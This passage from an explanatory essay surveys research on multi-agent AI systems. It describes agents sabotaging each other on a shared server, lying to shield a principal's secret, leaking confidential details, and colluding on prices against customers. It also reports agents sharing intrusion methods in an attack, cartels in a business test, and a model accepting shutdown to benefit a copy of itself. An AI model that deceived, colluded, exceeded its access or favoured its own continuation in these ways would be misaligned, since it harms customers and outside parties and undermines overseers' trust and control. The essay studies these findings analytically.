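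So the turf war seems to have been both a clash of interests and a failure by the agents to recognise who they were dealing with, although the experiment can't separate the two. Researchers could separate them by telling some agents, but not others, from the start who else was working on the server and for whom. Anthropic compared different models but doesn't report a comparison of this kind.

Agents can also ruin a shared system without misjudging anyone's motives. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is a social dilemma like the overfished lake, and knowing who the other agents worked for would not have increased the system's capacity.

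None of these figures shows how often such conflicts happen in practice. The researchers chose the clashing tasks and tested only Claude models. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the turf war, but gives no details.

### Agents that work for different organisations

Agents from different companies would usually run on separate computers, where they can't delete each other's files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong in this situation, using more than 2,500 recorded runs with recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each agent had its own principal, private information and tools, and could contact the others only by message.

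The 488 scenarios belonged to eight families:

| Principals' interests | Families | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Legal work, customer records, risk management, company data requests | 374 |
| Partly conflicting | Software engineering, security incidents | 56 |
| Opposed | Commerce, contract negotiation | 58 |

Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 types of failure, in four groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
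|---|---|---|
| Finding and using other agents | 5 | An agent never contacts the one that holds a document it needs |
| Keeping records consistent | 5 | Two sides file different versions of the same agreement |
| Checking claims | 4 | An agent notices a contradiction but does nothing about it |
| Conduct | 6 | An agent reveals private information to the other side |

The researchers don't claim to know how often each type occurs, because they designed the scenarios to diagnose failures, not to measure rates. They also labelled the runs using automated analysis, and people could check only some of the labels.

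Agents often ignored others that could have helped them, even when those agents were listed in a directory. They were much more likely to make contact if they were told in the task which agent held a missing document. In 46 runs, a lead agent using OpenAI's coding software sent no messages and never mentioned the agents in the directory. One such agent wrote that an expert report had not been provided, although another agent in its directory had it. The two agents had the same goal, so agents can fail to take account of others even without a conflict of interest.

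Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Some checks would have been impossible because agents couldn't open each other's private files, but agents also failed to act on contradictions they had already noticed.

In one scenario, a shopping agent needed eight tents by a deadline. The warehouse had 40, but the merchant's agent said only two were available and the rest depended on a delivery in 18 days. The shopping agent saw on a public list that a carton of the same tents was due to leave the warehouse in time. It pointed out the contradiction and asked for the stock figures, but the merchant's agent refused to give them and the shopping agent gave up.

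Stronger models may be better at noticing false claims. In a separate test by Anthropic, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. However, the shopping agent had already noticed the contradiction, so better detection alone would not have got it the tents.

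Agents can also fail their principals even when they reach an agreement. In the contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements (42%) left out gains that the two sides could have shared. In a dispute over an interrupted service, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the result, but the vendor's agent had revealed confidential details about the cause. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore recommend judging each agent separately by how well it served its own principal.

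### When a private reason blocks an agreement

Unlike the vendor's agent, a representative may have a secret that it can't keep without appearing unreasonable. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company where personal agents assign four employees to two tasks. Alice and Carol are both data scientists, and each task needs one of them. Bob has to work on the first task, and both women want to avoid him because he has harassed them. They have told other colleagues this in confidence, but not each other. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions not to reveal anything private.

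Both agents therefore want the second task, and the product manager Dan's agent keeps asking them for a concrete reason. An agent can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or accept the first task, with Bob. Refusing to explain is honest and keeps the secret, but it leaves the first task without a data scientist unless the other agent accepts it.

Taraz and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models. Of the 140 agents representing Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Forty-one of them made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the second task. Another 66 said only true things but presented a minor consideration as the real reason. The other 28 did not deceive anyone, and most of them refused to explain. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

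Instructions about confidentiality protected the secret but made deception more common. The table shows percentages of all 140 agents at each level.

| Instruction about confidentiality | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled using only true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% |

A simple instruction to be honest did not stop agents from making false claims. When Taraz and colleagues told agents never to lie on their employee's behalf, 30 out of 100 made false claims, compared with 28 without the instruction. The models' written reasoning suggests why. Of the 41 agents that made false claims under the general instruction, 20 first acknowledged that the claim was false, but 18 of these then talked themselves out of the objection.

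Other models made different choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not deceive in 11 of 20 cases, but it often revealed the secret. In a variation where Alice's agent could accept another meeting and use it as an excuse to miss Bob's, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in eight of ten runs. The results come from a single scenario, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The experiment also did not compare the models with people, many of whom would probably make a polite excuse to protect someone who had suffered harassment.

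The deadlocks sometimes suited Alice and Carol, because neither had to work with Bob as long as both agents refused to give way. But the deadlocks harmed their colleagues and the company. An agent that refused to give way may therefore have represented its principal well, although a false claim about her skills could damage her reputation if her colleagues discovered it.

### Identifying other agents

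If agents could see who else was working on a system, for whom and with what authority, they would be less likely to mistake legitimate work for an attack. But they may ignore this information unless their instructions draw attention to it, as Shekkizhar and colleagues found with their directories.

Knowing about the other principal's interests doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Taraz and colleagues examined 105 runs in which Alice's agent wrote to Carol's agent after reading messages where Alice and Carol discussed their shared wish to avoid Bob. In 74 runs, Alice's agent made some cooperative gesture, such as an assurance of support. In 26, it urged Carol's agent to take the task with Bob and made no such gesture. Some of these agents acknowledged that the women had the same problem, but reasoned that protecting Alice was their only duty. When another colleague whom Bob had harassed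 was available, the agents sometimes asked her to work with him instead.

### A channel for talking

A shared channel might have let the agents in the turf war discover the clash sooner. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for using a shared system, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, replacing the standard messaging protocol with a direct relay made no consistent difference. The content of the messages mattered more, and the agents often said too much in them.

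Communication can also help agents cooperate against outsiders. In another of Anthropic's experiments, sellers with a private channel began to fix prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways of breaking into computer systems, which helped them carry out an attack.

Talking doesn't make an agreement binding. Agents in the staffing scenario sometimes proposed a coin flip to decide who would work with Bob, but Alice's and Carol's agents usually refused. In one of the two runs when they did flip, the loser kept claiming the other task. Similarly, when two states draw lots for a prize, the loser may ignore the result. Some agents offered favours instead, such as help with a review, but no employee had authorised these promises, and they almost never changed the outcome.

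### Rules that agents cannot override

In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, safeguards worked best when the system enforced them. A sealed-bid auction that always chose the highest authorised bid gave the right result even when some bidders were deceptive. Unenforced warnings had less effect. In one software project, an agent responsible for security told another agent to block a malicious package, but that agent released the software anyway.

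*The Agents Called a Truce* recommends giving each agent only the access it needs and having the system halt when agents repeatedly overwrite each other's work. These measures would have made it much harder for the agents in the turf war to lock each other out. The agents could also have worked on separate copies of the backend and finished all three versions before anyone had to choose. But restricting access can't determine which user should get their preferred language.

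### Referring the dispute to people

Some agents in the turf war asked a person to settle the dispute. This was probably the best choice, because only the users could change the agents' instructions. If one manager had given contradictory orders by mistake, a short question could have ended the conflict.

Referral worked badly in the staffing scenario, but the test was unfair. Dan's agent usually took the dispute to the manager, Mary, whose own AI agent asked for the same private reasons. Alice's and Carol's agents often replied that the women would explain in person later. That may have been a good answer, since it let each woman decide what to reveal, but it counted as a failure because the tasks had to be assigned within half an hour. The researchers had also told the agents not to hand the decision to someone else, and the employees had told them not to wait for approval.

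An agent can ask its own principal for guidance without revealing anything to the other side. For instance, Alice's agent could ask her what it is allowed to say, or whether she would rather speak to Mary herself. Asking Mary to decide is riskier, because she might need to know about the harassment to decide well.

If the principals themselves disagree, someone with authority over both has to decide, which inside a company can be a manager. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents on the open internet may have no common rules or procedure for resolving disputes. Their principals would need to agree in advance on who will decide, or rely on a court.

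They would also need a rule for what the agents do while they wait. Telling them to stop making changes would prevent further damage, but it would favour whichever agent had installed its version last. In the turf war, a fairer rule would have been to restore the original Python backend until the users had decided.

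## AI sellers that fix prices: cooperation that harms outsiders

Talking helped the agents in the turf war stop sabotaging one another, but in another experiment from the same August 2026 post, it helped AI sellers agree on prices at their customers' expense. This is collusion, or cooperation among some parties that harms others.

### The price experiment

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. The market followed Bertrand competition, a standard model in which sellers choose their prices and customers favour the cheapest. If the products are also identical, undercutting should drive the price down to about 10.

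When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic also ran the game without direct channels. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves, as opposed to explicit collusion through meetings, messages or written agreements.

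Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed fully. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. The evidence is much stronger in the version with private messages, where the agents wrote down what they had agreed.

### Two sellers and one buyer

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20 for a lamp, and two sellers can each supply one at a cost of $10. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until both ask $11, and the buyer picks one of them at random. If they agree to ask $18, the buyer still buys. The table shows each party's average gain.

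| Price | Seller A | Seller B | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $9 | $10 |
| $18 | $4 | $4 | $2 | $10 |

Raising the price from $11 to $18 is a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, who each gain $3.50, but the buyer loses $7. If only the sellers count, their competition fits the broad definition of conflict, since another outcome would have been better for both. Once the buyer is included, both prices are on the Pareto frontier, and the agreement only moves money from the buyer to the sellers. Whether an agreement is "mutually beneficial" therefore depends on whose benefit counts.

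High prices can also destroy part of the gain. A second buyer who would pay up to $15 buys a lamp at $11 but not at $18, so the $5 gain from that sale is lost. The sellers still prefer $18, because one sale at that price earns them $8 in total, while two sales at $11 earn them $2.

Both sellers' representatives have been loyal in this example, at least if the agreement is legal. If it isn't, they have exposed the sellers to prosecution. An official at the US Department of Justice warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

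### How prices stay high without an agreement

Each seller has an incentive to undercut the other. If seller A asks $17 while B asks $18, A is certain to make the sale and earns $7 instead of an average of $4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma and, as in other such dilemmas, the sellers can sustain cooperation if they expect further sales.

With the grim trigger strategy, each seller goes back to $11 for good if the other undercuts it. Keeping to $18 then earns at least as much as undercutting if the chance of another sale is about 46% or more. The sellers don't have to discuss this, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

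Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to retaliate in this way by trial and error. Two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market and could not communicate. They earned 70–90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Programs with no memory, which could not punish price cuts, priced close to the competitive level.

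Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, because programs can also set high prices by mistake. Their programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle into stable behaviour, and few real firms could run that many.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report the same for GPT-5.2 in an August 2026 update of the paper.

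Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Another mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were high with both, but the first set led to profits close to those of a monopoly. A regulator who read that set would probably see nothing wrong.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents avoided price cuts. They reset a simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set much higher prices than it had with its original notes, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of why the agents avoided cuts.

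### Markets with different models

Rival firms will often use models from different developers, which might make it harder for them to settle on a high price. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects* with four sellers whose costs were 1.00 each. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 2.05. About 24% of potential demand went unserved at the higher price, and 2% at the competitive price. Lee used each developer's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as possible, and the sellers could not communicate.

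When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted above 2.05 and drove customers away, rather than because they competed. A regulator looking for unusually high profits would have missed the harm to those customers.

Markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive on average than markets with a single model. Only the market with one seller from each developer was. Gemini tended to raise market prices because it started higher than the others, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when they shared a market. They priced a few cents below it, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. This complicates deciding who should be liable, because the seller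 that raises the price may not be the one that profits most.

The way a firm uses a model also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products. Agents that chose a price every round, after seeing all recent prices, could keep prices high. When agents instead received summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated the mix of prices from which theirs were drawn, prices moved towards the competitive level. They conclude that inspecting the model and its instructions is not enough. They avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law, where Lee notes it generally requires an agreement.

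### The same abilities serve both purposes

A price agreement relies on the same abilities that make other agreements work. Each seller has to trust the other not to undercut it. It also has to signal the price it is aiming for, which it can do without a message by opening with a high price. Finally, it needs a credible threat, and the strategy that protects honest partners from cheating also protects price-fixers from each other. Programs that can read each other's code could make the threat even more credible.

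Removing these abilities from AI representatives would prevent the collusion that Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged as a downside in 2020, but it would also prevent useful agreements. For example, the two lamp sellers might share a delivery van, lowering each seller's cost from $10 to $8. If the price then settles at $10, each seller gains $1 on average instead of $0.50, and the buyer gains $10 instead of $9. The sellers would need the same trust and private channel to arrange this as to fix the price.

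A developer may be able to change how a model uses these abilities without removing them. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The change may also have made the model easier to exploit, which matters because a representative has to protect its principal from hostile agents.

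### Telling collusion from useful cooperation

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes that agents collude when they act together in a way that harms other agents or outside parties, and that otherwise they are just cooperating. The platform's operator decides what counts as harm, whatever the agents think. This test would count the $18 price as collusion, but not the shared van.

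However, the judge would have to be independent. A marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns $1.80 from a lamp sold at $18 but only $1.10 from one sold at $11, so it would be a poor judge of the buyer's interests.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found across nine language models that reading agents' reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion. The most collusive model accurately stated that it intended to cooperate, which a monitor could notice. But the model whose stated reasoning best matched how it set prices also charged customers more than the competitive price.

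An investigator with access to the software could test for collusion more directly. Using Fish and colleagues' method of resetting a simulation, the investigator could lower one seller's price and see whether the others punish the cut. This would help distinguish collusion from high prices set by mistake. Nobody can rerun a price war between human sellers in this way. But the investigator would need the agents as the firms use them, including their instructions, memory and price data.

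Another test is whether an agent can itself separate fair cooperation from unfair collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers agents secret tools and tells them openly that using these is unfair to others. It also offers fair tools for comparison. An agent that accepts a fair tool and refuses an unfair one would be selective in the right way, at least when told which tools are unfair, but sellers in a real market would have to recognise the unfairness without being told.

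### Warnings, fines and new competitors

Telling agents not to collude has limited effect. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on sellers using DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making sellers expect to pay damages brought prices close to it. Adding another active seller worked best. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a ban in the instructions with outside enforcement, in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, only enforcement reduced collusion.

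In the lamp example, each seller gains $3.50 per sale from the agreement, so the expected fine must be more than that to deter them. If the authorities catch one agreement in ten, the fine must be over $35 per sale, nearly twice the price of the lamp. Tacit collusion is probably harder to detect than an explicit agreement, so deterring it would require a still higher fine, and the law may not prohibit it.

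New competitors can help because a third seller with the same costs could offer the lamp at $17. But this gives the first two sellers a reason to keep the newcomer out, for example by persuading a supplier not to deal with it. That would also be cooperation at an outsider's expense. Garra calls the evidence preliminary. Relying on new competitors will work only where they can enter the market.

### Why one agent helps another

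In July 2026, agents from a single developer, OpenAI, coordinated an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Duclaux and colleagues note that some of the agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. An agent might help another because it values the other's success for its own sake, or because helping serves its own task. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) argues that these two motives can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. An agent that helps only because it shares the other's goal should stop when their goals diverge.

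They propose four kinds of experiment to separate the motives:

| What the researcher changes | Informative result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether future partners will learn of the agent's choice | The agent helps more when they will | Helping partly serves its own ends |
| The form of help, such as a task the other prefers instead of money | The agent still helps in a single encounter | It values the other's success |
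| A detail about the other agent that doesn't affect how useful it is to help | The agent's behaviour changes | It values the success of some agents for its own sake |
| A detail that does affect how useful it is to help | The agent's behaviour stays the same | Usefulness is not its reason |

Each conclusion depends on an assumption, for instance that a detail does not affect usefulness. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several experiments.

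They tried this in a simulation where models earned credits and paid 10 per round to keep running. A model whose balance fell below zero would shut down. Each model chose between packages of tasks that determined what it and another model would earn.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 credits to a copy described as its "continuation". It almost never did so for a copy described as a "fork" but otherwise identically. Usefulness can't explain the difference, so Perrault and Wilder infer that the model valued the continuation's success for its own sake. The model also gave other models more when future partners would see its choices, which suggests self-interest. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture of motives.

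Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as much as its own, and publicity made little difference. It was less protective of a model that spent its spare credits on video games. When told it was in a repeated evaluation scored by average credits, it began to favour copies of itself.

These results may not carry over to other settings. The models were playing a role in an obviously artificial environment, and Perrault and Wilder found that changes in framing could greatly alter their behaviour. Some differences in the models' behaviour did not appear in their written reasoning, so asking them for their reasons would not have settled the matter.

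An agent's motive for fixing prices matters because fines deter an agent that colludes for profit but may do less to deter one that cares about its fellow sellers. Profit seems the likelier motive in the pricing experiments, because Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without knowing that their competitor was software, let alone a copy of themselves. Researchers could check by telling the agents which round is the last, since a seller that cares only about its own profit would have no reason not to undercut its competitor in that round.

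An agent that values others' success might still treat customers badly if it values other sellers' success more than the buyer's. Perrault and Wilder's simulation can't show whose success such an agent would favour, because no third party loses when the two models gain. Adding a buyer to the simulation would test this.
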